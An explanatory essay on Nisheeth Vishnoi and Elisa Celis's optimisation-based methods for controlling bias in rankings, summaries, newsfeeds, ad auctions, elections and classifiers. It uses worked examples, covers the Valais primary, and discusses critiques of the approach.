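# Nisheeth Vishnoi's algorithmic approach to fairness and bias in AI

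## Bias as a problem of algorithm design

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others or gives a slanted picture of the world. For example, an image search for a profession may return almost only men, and software that advises courts on bail may rate Black defendants as riskier than comparable white ones. Some researchers audit such systems from outside, while others press for laws or better data. Nisheeth Vishnoi, a theoretical computer scientist at Yale University, focuses on the design of the algorithm itself. Working mostly with the computer scientist Elisa Celis, he specifies the conditions a fair output must meet, looks for the best output that meets them, and tries to prove how good the result is.

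Vishnoi graduated from IIT Bombay in 1999, took a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2004, and worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research before joining EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, according to IIT Bombay's *Prof. Nisheeth Vishnoi*. His background is in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for any computer to solve, and in optimisation, which seeks the best of many permitted solutions. dblp's *Nisheeth K. Vishnoi*, a computer science bibliography, includes work with Subhash Khot on the limits of approximation and a paper with Damian Straszak on the equivalence between the dynamics of slime mould and a standard numerical method. The fairness papers begin in 2016 with *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, written with Celis, Amit Deshpande and Tarun Kathuria, and Celis co-wrote most of those that followed. By early 2019 he was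 at Yale. The A+ Alliance, a group that works against gender bias in automated decisions, has him on its advisory board and lists him and Celis as co-founders of Yale's Computation and Society Initiative.

### Utility and constraints

In a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, during his years at EPFL, Vishnoi pointed out that the standard algorithms for ranking, classifying and summarising data all maximise some measure of utility, a single number such as the total relevance of a page of search results or the accuracy of a classifier. They were not designed to control bias in their output, so they could pass on the bias in their input or even make it worse. In *Towards Controlling Bias in AI Systems*, a talk at Caltech in March 2019, Vishnoi (2019) broadened the criticism, saying that fairness, explainability and accountability had "largely been an afterthought". He presented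 algorithms that control bias in their outputs, come with provable guarantees and often have a low "price of fairness".

An invented example illustrates these terms and shows how an algorithm that does not take gender into account can make an imbalance worse. Suppose an image search has ten pictures of chief executives and room to show four. Six are of men, with relevance scores of 95, 92, 90, 88, 70 and 60, and four are of women, with scores of 86, 84, 75 and 65. Women make up 40% of the pool, and their average score is only five points below the men's. But an algorithm that maximises total relevance shows four men and no women, because the four highest scores all belong to men.

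Gender is the protected attribute here, the characteristic by which the designer groups people or items when assessing fairness. A fairness constraint is a requirement on the output, for instance that at least two of the four pictures show women. The price of fairness is the utility lost by imposing that constraint.

| Women required among the four | Best total relevance | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
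| none | 365 | 0 |
| at least 1 | 363 | 2 (0.5%) |
| at least 2 | 357 | 8 (2.2%) |
| at least 3 | 340 | 25 (6.8%) |
| 4 | 310 | 55 (15.1%) |

The loss in the upper rows is small because of these particular scores. If the two best-placed women had scored 45 and 40, and the others less, requiring two women would reduce the total by 93 points, or about a quarter. The "often" in Vishnoi's Caltech claim is therefore an important qualification, and anyone who wants to rely on a small loss has to measure it on their own data. The calculation also assumes that the scores are accurate. If whoever produced them marked women down, some of the apparent loss is not real, a possibility central to Vishnoi's more recent talk, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in the Presence of Biased Data* (2025).

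There are 210 ways to choose four pictures from ten, few enough to check by hand, but about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from a hundred. Checking them all is unnecessary when there is only one protected attribute and its groups don't overlap. If at least two pictures must show women, for example, an algorithm can take the two best pictures of women and then fill the remaining places with the best of those left. This shortcut can fail when a designer adds limits on race, age and region, because each picture then counts towards several limits at once. Complexity theorists have strong reasons to think that, for some problems of this kind, no fast method always finds the best answer.

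This is why researchers look for an approximation guarantee, a proof that an algorithm's output is always within a stated factor of the best output that satisfies the constraint. In the example, the best row with two women scores 357, so a 90% guarantee would mean a total of at least 321.3. The guarantee limits only the utility lost through approximation. The constraint itself can also reduce utility, and even a strong guarantee does not limit that loss.

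The user decides which attribute matters, how to divide people into groups and where to set the limits. The algorithm takes these decisions as input, along with the scores. On their group's website, Controlling Bias, Celis and Vishnoi call for "context-aware design" and offer prototypes for image search, newsfeeds, elections and online advertising. One prototype, a classification method that IBM has included in its fairness toolkit, lets the user choose among a range of fairness measures.

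### The optimisation underneath

The image search can be written as an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the page shows picture i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be that picture's score. The task is to maximise Σwᵢxᵢ, subject to Σxᵢ = 4 and to the sum of xᵢ over the pictures of women being at least 2. If xᵢ may take any value between 0 and 1, so that a fraction of a picture can be chosen, this becomes a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Computers can solve even very large linear programs quickly. If the groups do not overlap, at least one best solution always uses only whole pictures. With overlapping groups, the best solution may contain fractions, which the designer must round without losing much utility or breaking the limits.

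Linear programs are a type of convex problem, the subject of Vishnoi's 2021 textbook, *Algorithms for Convex Optimization*. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so if no small step from a point leads to a better one, that point is the best anywhere. In the book, which grew out of courses he had taught since 2014, Vishnoi derives four families of methods from first principles and works out how long each takes to run.

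Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the direction where the function falls fastest. Mirror descent is similar but measures distance in a way that suits the problem. When the unknowns are probabilities, this leads to a rule that multiplies each option's weight up or down according to how well it has done. Interior point methods add a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the permitted region, then gradually weaken it so that the solution moves from inside the region towards the optimum. Cutting plane methods enclose the optimum in a large region, test a point near the region's centre and discard a part that cannot contain the optimum. The ellipsoid method, the best known of these, can work even when there are too many constraints to write out, if some procedure can find a constraint that the current point violates.

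The book's theme is how continuous methods help with discrete choices, and its applications include sending as much as possible through a network and pairing items off. It does not cover fairness, but its theme connects it to the fairness papers, where the choices are also discrete because a person is either on the shortlist or off it.

Linear programming is the most direct link between bias and algorithm design. According to GGBA (2022), the economic promotion agency for western Switzerland, the voting platform FairElection runs on an EPFL algorithm that uses linear programming to respect both the votes and the chosen criteria for representation, and a version of the election method has been used in a primary in the canton of Valais.

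Duality, which has its own chapter in the book, replaces a hard limit with a bonus or penalty inside the goal. If the image search adds a fixed bonus to every woman's score and shows the top four, any bonus above 6 and below 17 points produces the same row as the two-woman constraint. Those endpoints are also the table's figures for the additional points lost by requiring a second woman and then a third. A constraint and a suitable adjustment of scores can therefore describe the same policy, which matters when someone accepts the constraint but objects to the adjustment.

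The book's last chapter applies the ellipsoid method to the maximum entropy problem. Among all probability distributions that match certain stated averages, the one with maximum entropy is the most spread out and so adds the fewest further assumptions. Celis, Vijay Keswani and Vishnoi used this principle to rebalance biased datasets in a 2020 paper, the year before the book came out. In the Max Planck talk, Vishnoi said that the search for unbiased ways of summarising data had in turn led to new questions about entropy, polynomials and computational complexity.

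### What he has said in public

Theorems about constraints assume that the world recorded in the data is not the one to aim for. Vishnoi gave his reasons at a workshop of Indian computer scientists in Mysore, which Singh (2017) covered in *Humanising Algorithms* for the news site The Ken. He told the participants that it was unclear whether data were driving human behaviour or the reverse, and that something being common now does not show that it ought to have been. He also wanted people to have a way to challenge an algorithm's biased decision, as they can take another person's biased decision to court. When a colleague cited the American election and proposed keeping humans out of the loop because they bring biases, Vishnoi objected that this amounted to questioning democracy.

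Later in 2017 the Indian newspaper Mint interviewed Vishnoi about Beauty.AI, an international beauty contest judged by a machine. The program had learned from pictures of past winners, and it chose winners by skin colour. In the article, *When artificial intelligence goes wrong*, Vishnoi called this a classic example of bias creeping into an algorithm. Celis blamed "careless algorithm design" rather than malice. The contest fits their account well, since the designers gave the program a goal and biased data but set no limit on the result.

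Vishnoi also worried in that interview that algorithms change the opinions of the people who use them. When a platform detects that a reader slightly prefers one politician, it shows more articles on that side, and the articles strengthen the preference. "The opinions of human beings are malleable," he said, citing the use of bots in the American election as an example. The article gives no measurement of how many opinions changed. The feedback loop is plausible without one, but how much a constraint on newsfeeds could help depends heavily on how strong the effect is.

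EPFL publicised a proposal for such a constraint in April 2018. In *When our view of the world is distorted by algorithms* (2018), Celis and Vishnoi suggested that a platform might reserve at least 10% of a newsfeed for views opposed to the user's own. Vishnoi said they had wanted to show that an algorithm could do this and remain just as effective, because platforms like Facebook depend on advertising revenue. A 10% minimum guarantees that opposing views appear in the feed, but no property of the algorithm can settle whether readers click on them or become more moderate.

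Vishnoi made his plainest remarks on regulation in the same announcement. He described personalisation algorithms as "totally unregulated", said that as a citizen he felt powerless over the content he saw, and warned that the situation could become dangerous for democracy. His warning was about newsfeeds rather than AI in general, and he did not propose a particular law. He and Celis had recently presented the project in Geneva to delegates of human rights agencies, including members of the UN human rights office.

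### The abstraction objection

The most serious criticism of this approach came from within the fairness research community. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that abstraction, which hides detail to make a problem manageable, can make technical remedies for unfairness "ineffective, inaccurate", and at times dangerous. Computer scientists define fairness as a property of inputs and outputs, but much of what makes a decision fair or unfair may lie outside both.

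A hiring tool can provably put two women on every shortlist of four and still leave women no better off, because the manager who reads the shortlists goes on hiring men. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, in which the designer models the software but leaves out the people around it. Their formalism trap is the assumption that mathematics can fully capture a concept like fairness, parts of which concern procedure and remain open to dispute. For example, a rejected applicant may care most about getting an explanation and a chance to appeal, which a count of women on the shortlist doesn't measure.

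They also warn against carrying a solution from one social setting to another. This warning applies to a feature of Vishnoi's programme that a theorist would call a strength, its use of one template for pictures, news, advertisements and parliamentary seats. Requiring a minimum number of women in image search results affects how a profession is portrayed, while requiring it in an election affects who holds power. The remaining two traps they describe are overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of those around it, and failing to consider that the best remedy might involve no new technology. They recommend that designers focus on process over solutions and use models that include social actors. De Troya and colleagues (2025) returned to the concern, noting that the simplification that makes software development possible can remove the nuance that social problems require.

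Vishnoi could reply that his algorithms contain no theory of fairness. They find the best output within limits that somebody has chosen for a particular setting, so a different setting calls for different limits, or for none. This answers much of the worry about formalism, because the user can still argue about the definition and change it. It also helps with portability, as long as people reconsider the limits each time. It does much less about the framing trap, because the manager in the hiring example is still outside the model, whatever limits the user sets.

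The approach also leaves the hardest decision to the user without specifying who the user should be. In the newsfeed proposal, the platform sets the 10%. It presumably also decides which views count as opposed, and it earns money from the attention of the people it is sorting. A citizen who feels powerless over the content on the screen, as Vishnoi said he did, gains no control unless a legislature or the platform grants it. People can also disagree about whether a case involves bias, and an optimiser could enforce either view equally well. Singh reports that one example at the Mysore workshop was the airline IndiGo's all-female cabin crews, which some considered a bias and others a business decision that makes the aircraft lighter and saves fuel.

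Other researchers have begun to build tools that offer some of these choices to people without technical training. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents FairAware, a dashboard co-designed with 15 participants, which displays the fairness of a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers. It uses two measures for groups and two for individuals, one of which checks whether a recommendation would change if the candidate's recorded sex were different. Users weight the measures with sliders and set their own age bands. The choice of bands matters because a system that neglects people over 60 can look acceptable if the only band is "over 40". The sliders change the fairness score on the dashboard but not the recommendations, which are up to whoever runs the system.

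## Rankings, summaries and elections with limits on representation

A page of image search results can include two women among its four pictures and still put both at the bottom, where fewer people look. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) address this by setting limits on representation for the top position, the top two, the top three and so on.

### Limits at every depth of a ranking

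The method starts from a table whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the value of showing item i in place j. A common choice is discounted cumulative gain, which multiplies an item's relevance by a factor that shrinks further down the ranking. For each group ℓ and each depth k, the user supplies a lower bound Lₖℓ and an upper bound Uₖℓ on how many of the first k items come from that group. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if item i occupies place j and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise ΣWᵢⱼxᵢⱼ while keeping every group within its bounds at every depth, with one item in each place and no item used twice.

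Suppose three men have relevance scores of 10, 9 and 8, and two women have scores of 7 and 6. The page has four places, and the discount for place j is 1/log₂(j + 1). At most one man may appear in the top two and at most two in the top four. A greedy method fills the page from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring person left who breaks no limit. The man with 10 goes first. The man with 9 would be the second man in the top two, so the woman with 7 takes second place and he comes third. The man with 8 would be the third man in the top four, so the last place goes to the woman with 6.

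| Place | Discount | Without limits | Value | With limits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | man, 10 | 10.00 | man, 10 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | man, 9 | 5.68 | woman, 7 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | man, 8 | 4.00 | man, 9 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | woman, 7 | 3.01 | woman, 6 | 2.58 |
| Total | | | 22.69 | | 21.50 |

The fairness limits lower the ranking's total value by 1.19, or about 5%. Most of that loss comes from the limit on the whole page, which alone would give the order 10, 9, 7, 6 and lower the value by 0.93. Moving a woman into the top two lowers it by another 0.26.

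Celis and colleagues prove that this greedy method always finds the best ranking if each item belongs to one group, only upper bounds apply, and placing the better of two items higher never lowers the total. Then the members of each group should appear in order of score, so the method only has to choose which group fills each place. Its running time grows with m + np, for m items, n places and p groups. A platform can therefore balance its results by gender, or by one set of age bands, exactly and quickly. With two groups and every place filled, upper bounds are enough, because "at most one man in the top two" also means at least one woman. With more groups, a minimum may need a slower exact method, which takes time roughly proportional to n²m.

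Overlapping groups make the problem much harder, as they did for unordered pages. If items may have three attributes each, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every case. The proof uses the known hard problem of choosing n teams with no member in common from a list of possible three-person teams. Each possible team becomes an item, and each person becomes an attribute that may appear only once, so filling the ranking's n places means finding n such teams. The paper leaves the case of two attributes open.

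This means software may be unable to determine quickly whether a set of limits is impossible or just hard to satisfy. The result concerns worst cases, though, and small problems can often still be solved quickly. The paper also gives an exact method whose running time depends mainly on n to the power q, where q is the number of different combinations of attributes. Two genders and three age bands make six combinations, so a ranking with ten places requires considering about a million partial rankings, which is manageable, while one with a hundred places requires considering about a trillion.

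If suitable items are plentiful, there is also a method whose running time grows linearly with the size of the input. For each place, at least n items must belong only to groups whose upper bounds increase at that place. The method goes through all pairs of item and place from the most valuable to the least, and accepts each pair that breaks no limit. Each accepted pair can displace at most one pair with the same item, one with the same place, and one for each of the item's attributes, so the result is within a factor of Δ + 2 of the best, where Δ is the largest number of attributes any item has. A second pass fills the gaps but restarts the count for each group, so the finished list may contain up to twice as many members of a group as its upper bound allows.

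With three attributes per item, the guarantee is only a fifth of the best possible value. The doubling is a bigger problem for anyone who wants gender balance, since a limit of five men in the top ten could become ten, which would make the limit meaningless. Celis and colleagues point this out and leave it as an open problem. They expect better results on real lists, because the bad cases require very valuable items with many attributes, but they report no experiments. It is safer to count the groups in the finished list than to rely on the theorem.

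They also note that individuals can lose out, because two items with equal scores can have different chances of appearing, depending on their groups. They accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may need further thought. In the example, the woman with a score of 6 gets a place and the man with 8 does not, which is hard to defend to him unless the scores are biased.

### Summaries that are varied and balanced

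The ranking objective adds up each item's value separately, so two nearly identical pictures both count in full. A good summary of a large dataset avoids such repetition. In *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018) looked for summaries that are both varied and balanced, expanding the 2016 workshop paper that began the fairness work.

They use a determinantal point process, a way of choosing items at random that favours dissimilar ones. Each item is represented by a vector, a list of numbers describing its features. The diversity of a set S is G(S) = det(V_S V_Sᵀ), where the rows of V_S are the vectors of the chosen items. G(S) is the squared volume of the slanted box that these vectors span, and the process picks each set with probability proportional to G(S). For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, G(S) is sin²θ. A pair at right angles scores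 1, while a pair at 30 degrees scores 0.25, so it comes up a quarter as often. Two identical items score 0, so they never appear together.

A set of pictures can vary in features such as colour, pose and background and still show only men. The paper cites a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, which found that women made up 11% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" but 27% of actual chief executives.

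Celis and colleagues let the user set an exact quota for each of several non-overlapping groups. They rule out every set that misses the quotas and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. They prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the original of all those that meet the quotas. Drawing from it exactly is intractable in general, so they use an approximate algorithm. It picks a group with room left in its quota and draws one of its items with probability proportional to the squared length of the item's vector. It then subtracts from every other vector the part that points in the same direction as the chosen item's vector. A near copy of the chosen item then has a very short vector and is unlikely to be selected.

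The output always meets the quotas, but the theorem gives only a weak bound on its probabilities. For a summary of 20 men and 20 women, even with the most favourable data, the theorem allows a set to appear up to (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, times as often as it should. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

For one of these, the researchers collected pictures from Google with four queries, "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female". They kept all the pictures of women and changed the number of pictures of men, from 10% to 50% of the pool. They then drew 40 pictures, roughly a first page of results, with a quota of half men and half women, and repeated the draw 200 times. Across the four combinations of gender and profession, the summaries with quotas were significantly more balanced than those from uniform random choice or the ordinary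 determinantal process. They were also significantly more varied than random summaries and summaries that sampled men and women separately. Summaries from the ordinary process were more varied on average than those with quotas, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The quota fixes the gender split, so it partly guarantees the gain in balance. The more informative result is how little the quota reduced variety, although a non-significant difference does not prove that there was no reduction. The search queries supplied the gender labels, which a real search engine would have to get some other way.

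A second experiment used 5,000 American census records, 14.3% of them from non-Caucasian people. Raising that share to half in a 400-record summary lowered the average logarithm of diversity from 487 to 476, with a standard deviation of 12. Sampling the two groups separately gave only 366, because records chosen from one group could then duplicate those chosen from the other. *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (2020) includes a similar census test for data that arrive as a stream, and replaces exact quotas with a range of about 10% either side of each racial group's share.

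### News feeds and advertisements

The same approach works when a platform chooses one item at a time. News feeds often learn from clicks with a bandit algorithm, which mostly shows what has done well so far and occasionally tries something else. *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) puts limits on the types of content such an algorithm may show. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) presents a demonstration with two feeds side by side. One adapts to the reader only within limits the user has set, while the other is an ordinary feed that can drift until every article comes from one side. Advertisements can also reach a skewed audience without anyone intending it. If a clothing company bids only for women and an employer bids equally for everyone, the clothing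 company wins many of the slots shown to women, and the job advertisement reaches mostly men. In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) limit the share of each advertiser's audience that may come from each group. They prove that the most profitable auction within these limits shifts each advertiser's adjusted bid by a fixed amount for each type of user. In tests on bidding data from Yahoo, giving every advertiser even coverage across user types cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue.

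### Choosing a committee

An election for several seats is like a ranking in which the order of the winners doesn't matter. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2018) uses the votes to score every possible committee of k members and looks for the highest-scoring one with between ℓᵢ and uᵢ members from each group i. Candidates may belong to several groups. The paper's example is New Zealand's parliament, which has to represent political parties, special interest groups and Māori.

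The score need not be a simple count of votes. An airline choosing films for a flight wants each passenger to find something appealing, and a passenger who already has one good film gains little from a second. Such diminishing returns make the best committee harder to find. When each candidate belongs to only one group, the researchers' algorithm guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score, and no fast method can do better in general unless a central belief of complexity theory is wrong. If each voter backs one favourite, the researchers can find the exact best committee provided no candidate belongs to more than two groups. With three groups, the same difficulty arises as in ranking, and even checking whether any committee meets the limits is NP-hard. Looser limits help in practice. If each group's limits are at least five percentage points above and below its share of the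 candidates, even a committee drawn at random is likely to meet them.

### The primary in Valais

Appel Citoyen, a new political movement in the Swiss canton of Valais, used a voting method from Celis and Vishnoi's group to choose its 96 candidates for an assembly that would rewrite the canton's constitution. Citizens had chosen in 2018 to give this task to an elected assembly of 130 members. Appel Citoyen wanted to offer places on its lists to people without a party, so it held a primary in eight districts. The group describes its method as "Deployed in Swiss elections", which refers to this primary. The winners then stood in the assembly election, which used proportional representation without the method's limits on representation.

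*Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (Evequoz, Rochel and colleagues, 2022) describes the primary in detail. Celis and Keswani are co-authors, but Vishnoi is not. Florian Evequoz and Johan Rochel sat on the movement's board, so the paper is partly the organisers' own account. Their earlier article in French, *Le Pacte de Représentation* (Rochel and Evéquoz, 2019), is too.

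The primary had two votes. In June 2018 the board put forward three criteria: equal numbers of men and women, minimum numbers for three age bands, and reserved places for different parts of each district. Anyone living in Valais could register, including foreigners, and 347 people took part. They approved gender parity with 74.9% in favour, the age minimums with 76.9% and the regional places with 70.0%. Voters could accept or reject each criterion but did not draft them. Rochel and Evéquoz acknowledge that the movement could have invited proposals from its members, and mention income and education as other possible criteria.

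In September, 1,308 people voted on 151 candidates. Each voter could support as many candidates as the district had places, and did not have to balance the ballot. For each district, an integer linear program then found the list with the most total votes among those that met all three criteria. Standard software can solve a problem of this size exactly within seconds, so the primary used the group's formulation of the problem but did not need its approximation algorithms.

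The criteria reduced the winners' vote total most in the district of Monthey, where 28 candidates competed for 17 places. The 17 most popular candidates had 1,507 votes in total, and the winning list had 1,440, or 4.4% fewer. Four candidates with 56 to 64 votes lost their places to four with 27 to 49.

The published results also show which criteria mattered there. Without any criteria, women would have won nine or ten of the 17 places, because a man and a woman tied for the last one. With all three, they won nine. The age and regional criteria alone would have produced the same list of winners, so gender parity had no separate effect. Evequoz and colleagues give the minimum for people over 65 as 10% in each district, which would be two places in Monthey, but the organisers published a minimum of four. Only four people over 65 stood, so all of them were certain of a place. Two had enough votes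 to win anyway, so the age criterion was decisive for the other two.

Across all eight districts, the lists contained 48 men and 48 women and drew on 40 of the 63 municipalities. The candidates were already almost evenly split, with 77 men and 74 women, and in four districts the winners were those with the most votes. The criteria also guaranteed places to 31 candidates before anyone had voted, because too few others in their categories had stood, so about a third of the 96 places were effectively uncontested.

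The criteria may have had more influence on who ran than on who won. One candidate wrote in a newspaper that she ran because the mechanism gave women a real chance of a place on the list. There was no comparable primary without the criteria, so nobody knows how many others ran for the same reason.

The organisers recorded objections but did not report a survey of participants. Some people thought that the candidates with the most votes should always win, and that some older candidates had been elected only because of their age. Others feared that a machine had made the choice, and a local commentator wrote that "candidates were chosen by a robot". Rochel and Evéquoz answer that ordinary elections with districts and party lists also pass over candidates with more votes than some of the winners. They add that the algorithm had no discretion, since it only searched for the best list under criteria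 the voters had approved.

Both replies are fair, but a district result is much easier to follow. The organisers published the anonymised ballots and the source code, and gave each voter a code to find their own ballot. This let people check the count, but losing candidates still wanted to know why they had lost. In Monthey, part of the reason was that the list needed two more people from an under-represented region, and those places went to the most popular man and woman still available there.

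Evequoz and colleagues recommend letting people try different criteria and see how their own characteristics would affect their chances. Prototype Fund's project page *FairElection* describes a tool that parties, associations and companies can use for their own selections. The tool also lets anyone change the criteria for the 2019 election to the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, and see how the council's membership would have differed.

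## Fair classifiers, rebalanced data and generative models

A classifier sorts people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and to refuse. Unlike a shortlist or a parliament, it usually has no fixed number of places to reserve, so a fairness constraint compares how it treats different groups. The simplest comparison is the statistical rate, which is the lowest rate of favourable decisions for any group divided by the highest. If a bank approves 30% of women and 50% of men, its statistical rate is 0.6. This is below 0.8, a common threshold because American employment law has a similar "80% rule".

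A ratio is stricter than a difference when favourable decisions are rare. Approval rates of 5% and 0% are only five percentage points apart, but their ratio is zero.

### One method for many measures

By 2018 researchers had built separate algorithms for several measures of fairness, but many of these algorithms came without guarantees. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which Vishnoi co-wrote, offered a single "meta-algorithm" for eleven fairness measures. The user chooses a measure and a threshold, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that meets that threshold.

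Some of these measures are harder to handle than others. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves, and the number of would-be defaulters does not depend on the classifier. The false discovery rate is the share of approved people who default, so approving one more person can change both the numerator and the denominator. Predictive parity requires such fractions to be similar across groups. This makes the problem non-convex, so a method that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at a poor one.

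The researchers get around this by replacing the comparison between groups with fixed limits. "At most 20% of approved people may default" means that defaults must not exceed 0.2 times approvals, and both sides of that are sums. Nobody knows which limits suit the best fair classifier, so the algorithm tries a series of them. With a threshold of 0.8 and steps of 0.01, it solves 80 problems. One requires every group's rate to lie between 40% and 51.25%, and the next between 41% and 52.5%. At least one of these ranges contains all the group rates of the best fair classifier. The most accurate of the 80 answers is therefore at least as accurate as that classifier, although its ratio may fall slightly short of the threshold (40 divided by 51.25 is 0.78). Applying two fairness measures at once would require solving 6,400 problems.

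The solution to each of these problems has a simple form. Without fairness constraints, the most accurate classifier approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, and the constraints move that cut-off. If the classifier may use the applicant's group, a constraint on the statistical rate gives each group its own cut-off, for example a 50% chance of repayment for men and 42% for women. If it may not use the group, two applicants with the same recorded features always get the same decision, but the cut-off still shifts for features that are more common in one group.

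All this assumes that the algorithm has the true probability that each kind of applicant will repay. In practice it estimates these probabilities by fitting a statistical model to past data, and both the accuracy and the fairness guarantees weaken as the estimates get further from the true values.

Celis and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender was the protected attribute. The last two columns below show the lower group's value divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equality.

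| Constraint | Accuracy | Statistical rate | False discovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Statistical rate | 77% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery | 83% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 44% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The constraint on the statistical rate had its intended effect but lowered accuracy by six points. That loss is larger than it looks, because only about a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, and a program that always answered "no" would be right about 75% of the time. With both constraints, accuracy fell well below that baseline.

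Some rival methods did better on particular tests. One reached a statistical rate of 0.83 on Adult with 79% accuracy. On COMPAS, ProPublica's dataset of American criminal defendants, the meta-algorithm's false discovery ratio between Black and white defendants never rose much above 0.80, while a competitor reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues attribute this to the bell-shaped distributions they had fitted to the data, which matched COMPAS poorly. On a German credit dataset of about 1,000 people, their method did better, reaching 0.99 compared with about 0.85 for the best of the others.

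IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 includes the method as MetaFairClassifier. This version supports two of the eleven measures, statistical rate and false discovery rate.

### Measures that conflict

The table also illustrates a standard objection to fairness constraints, that a classifier usually cannot satisfy several reasonable measures at once. Using a constraint to raise the statistical rate to 0.89 nearly halved the false discovery ratio.

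Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group would repay but only 20 in the second. The bank makes errors at the same rate in both groups, approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, will repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, will default | 10 | 16 |
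| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| Defaults among approved | 20% | 50% |

The bank is perfectly fair by the standard of equal error rates. But its statistical rate is 0.64, and an approved applicant from the second group is two and a half times as likely to default as one from the first. In any realistic case, the bank can have both equal error rates and equal default rates among approved applicants only if both groups repay equally often or it never approves a defaulter. Celis and colleagues cite Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan for analyzing this trade-off.

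Vishnoi and his colleagues say the user must choose the fairness metric. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) give some guidance in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*. They suggest the statistical rate for lending; the false positive rate for predicting reoffending, because it counts people wrongly labelled high-risk; and the false discovery rate for medical decisions where unnecessary treatment is costly. They also want users and designers to discuss the choice, with regular public audits and feedback from the people affected.

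The reply is limited, but I accept it because no theorem can show whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval.

But a user who can choose any fairness measure can pick one that the system already passes. On the Adult dataset, the unconstrained classifier has a false discovery ratio of 0.84 and a statistical rate of 0.33, so a company could announce that it meets a threshold of 0.8 on the first measure without changing the classifier.

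### When the group labels are wrong

Enforcing a fairness constraint also requires knowing who belongs to which group. People may misreport their group, clerks make mistakes, and American lenders are often not allowed to use race or sex for loans other than mortgages. Organisations sometimes guess a person's race from surname and address instead, which introduces other errors.

Random errors in group labels make a biased system look fairer than it is. Suppose the bank that approves 50% of men and 30% of women has 1,000 applicants of each sex, and 30% of each group are recorded as the wrong sex. The 1,000 people recorded as men are then 700 men and 300 women, of whom the bank approves 350 and 90, or 44% overall. It approves 36% of those recorded as women. The recorded statistical rate is 0.82, which passes the threshold, while the true rate is 0.6.

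If the error rates are known, the mixing can be undone. Let a and b be the true numbers of approved men and women. The recorded counts give 0.7a + 0.3b = 440 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 360, so a = 500 and b = 300. Celis and colleagues build this correction into the constraint, for any number of groups and for ratios such as the false discovery rate. Solving the equations means dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.4, so chance fluctuations in the counts can grow by a factor of up to 2.5. As the labels become closer to random, the divisor approaches zero and the correction becomes useless.

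They prove that, with enough data, the corrected method very probably fits the data at least as well as the best fair classifier and falls only slightly short of the fairness threshold. With error rates of 30% and 10%, an allowed shortfall of 0.15 and typical values for the other parameters, the bound as stated requires more than 60 billion records, while the version of the Adult dataset they used has 48,842.

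The experiments are therefore the better evidence, and their results are encouraging but flawed. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the women and 10% of the men in the Adult dataset. A target of 0.9 on the uncorrected labels produced a statistical rate of 0.68, while the corrected constraint produced 0.85. Accuracy was 76% in both cases. However, the test data contained the same kind of label errors, which make the groups' rates look more similar, so the true figures are probably lower. On the COMPAS dataset with three racial groups, the correction raised the statistical rate from 0.66 to 0.91 but cut accuracy from 67% to 55%. Always predicting the more common outcome there would be right about 53% of the time.

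### Errors chosen by an adversary

The correction assumes that errors are random within each group. This assumption fails if applicants misreport strategically, or if software that guesses race repeatedly misclassifies the same kinds of people. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) therefore assume an adversary who sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm, and may change the group labels of any fraction η of the people.

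Their defence adds a constraint to the fairness threshold: the classifier must also give favourable decisions to enough people in every group. If approved women make up only 1% of all applicants, an adversary who relabels 1% of applicants can double their number or reduce it to zero, but the same attack has little effect if they make up 20%.

The accuracy guarantee holds because changing a fraction η of the labels can alter any classifier's measured error by at most η. The measured error may be up to η too low for the classifier the algorithm chooses and up to η too high for the best fair classifier. With enough data, the chosen classifier's true error is therefore at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier. No algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than η.

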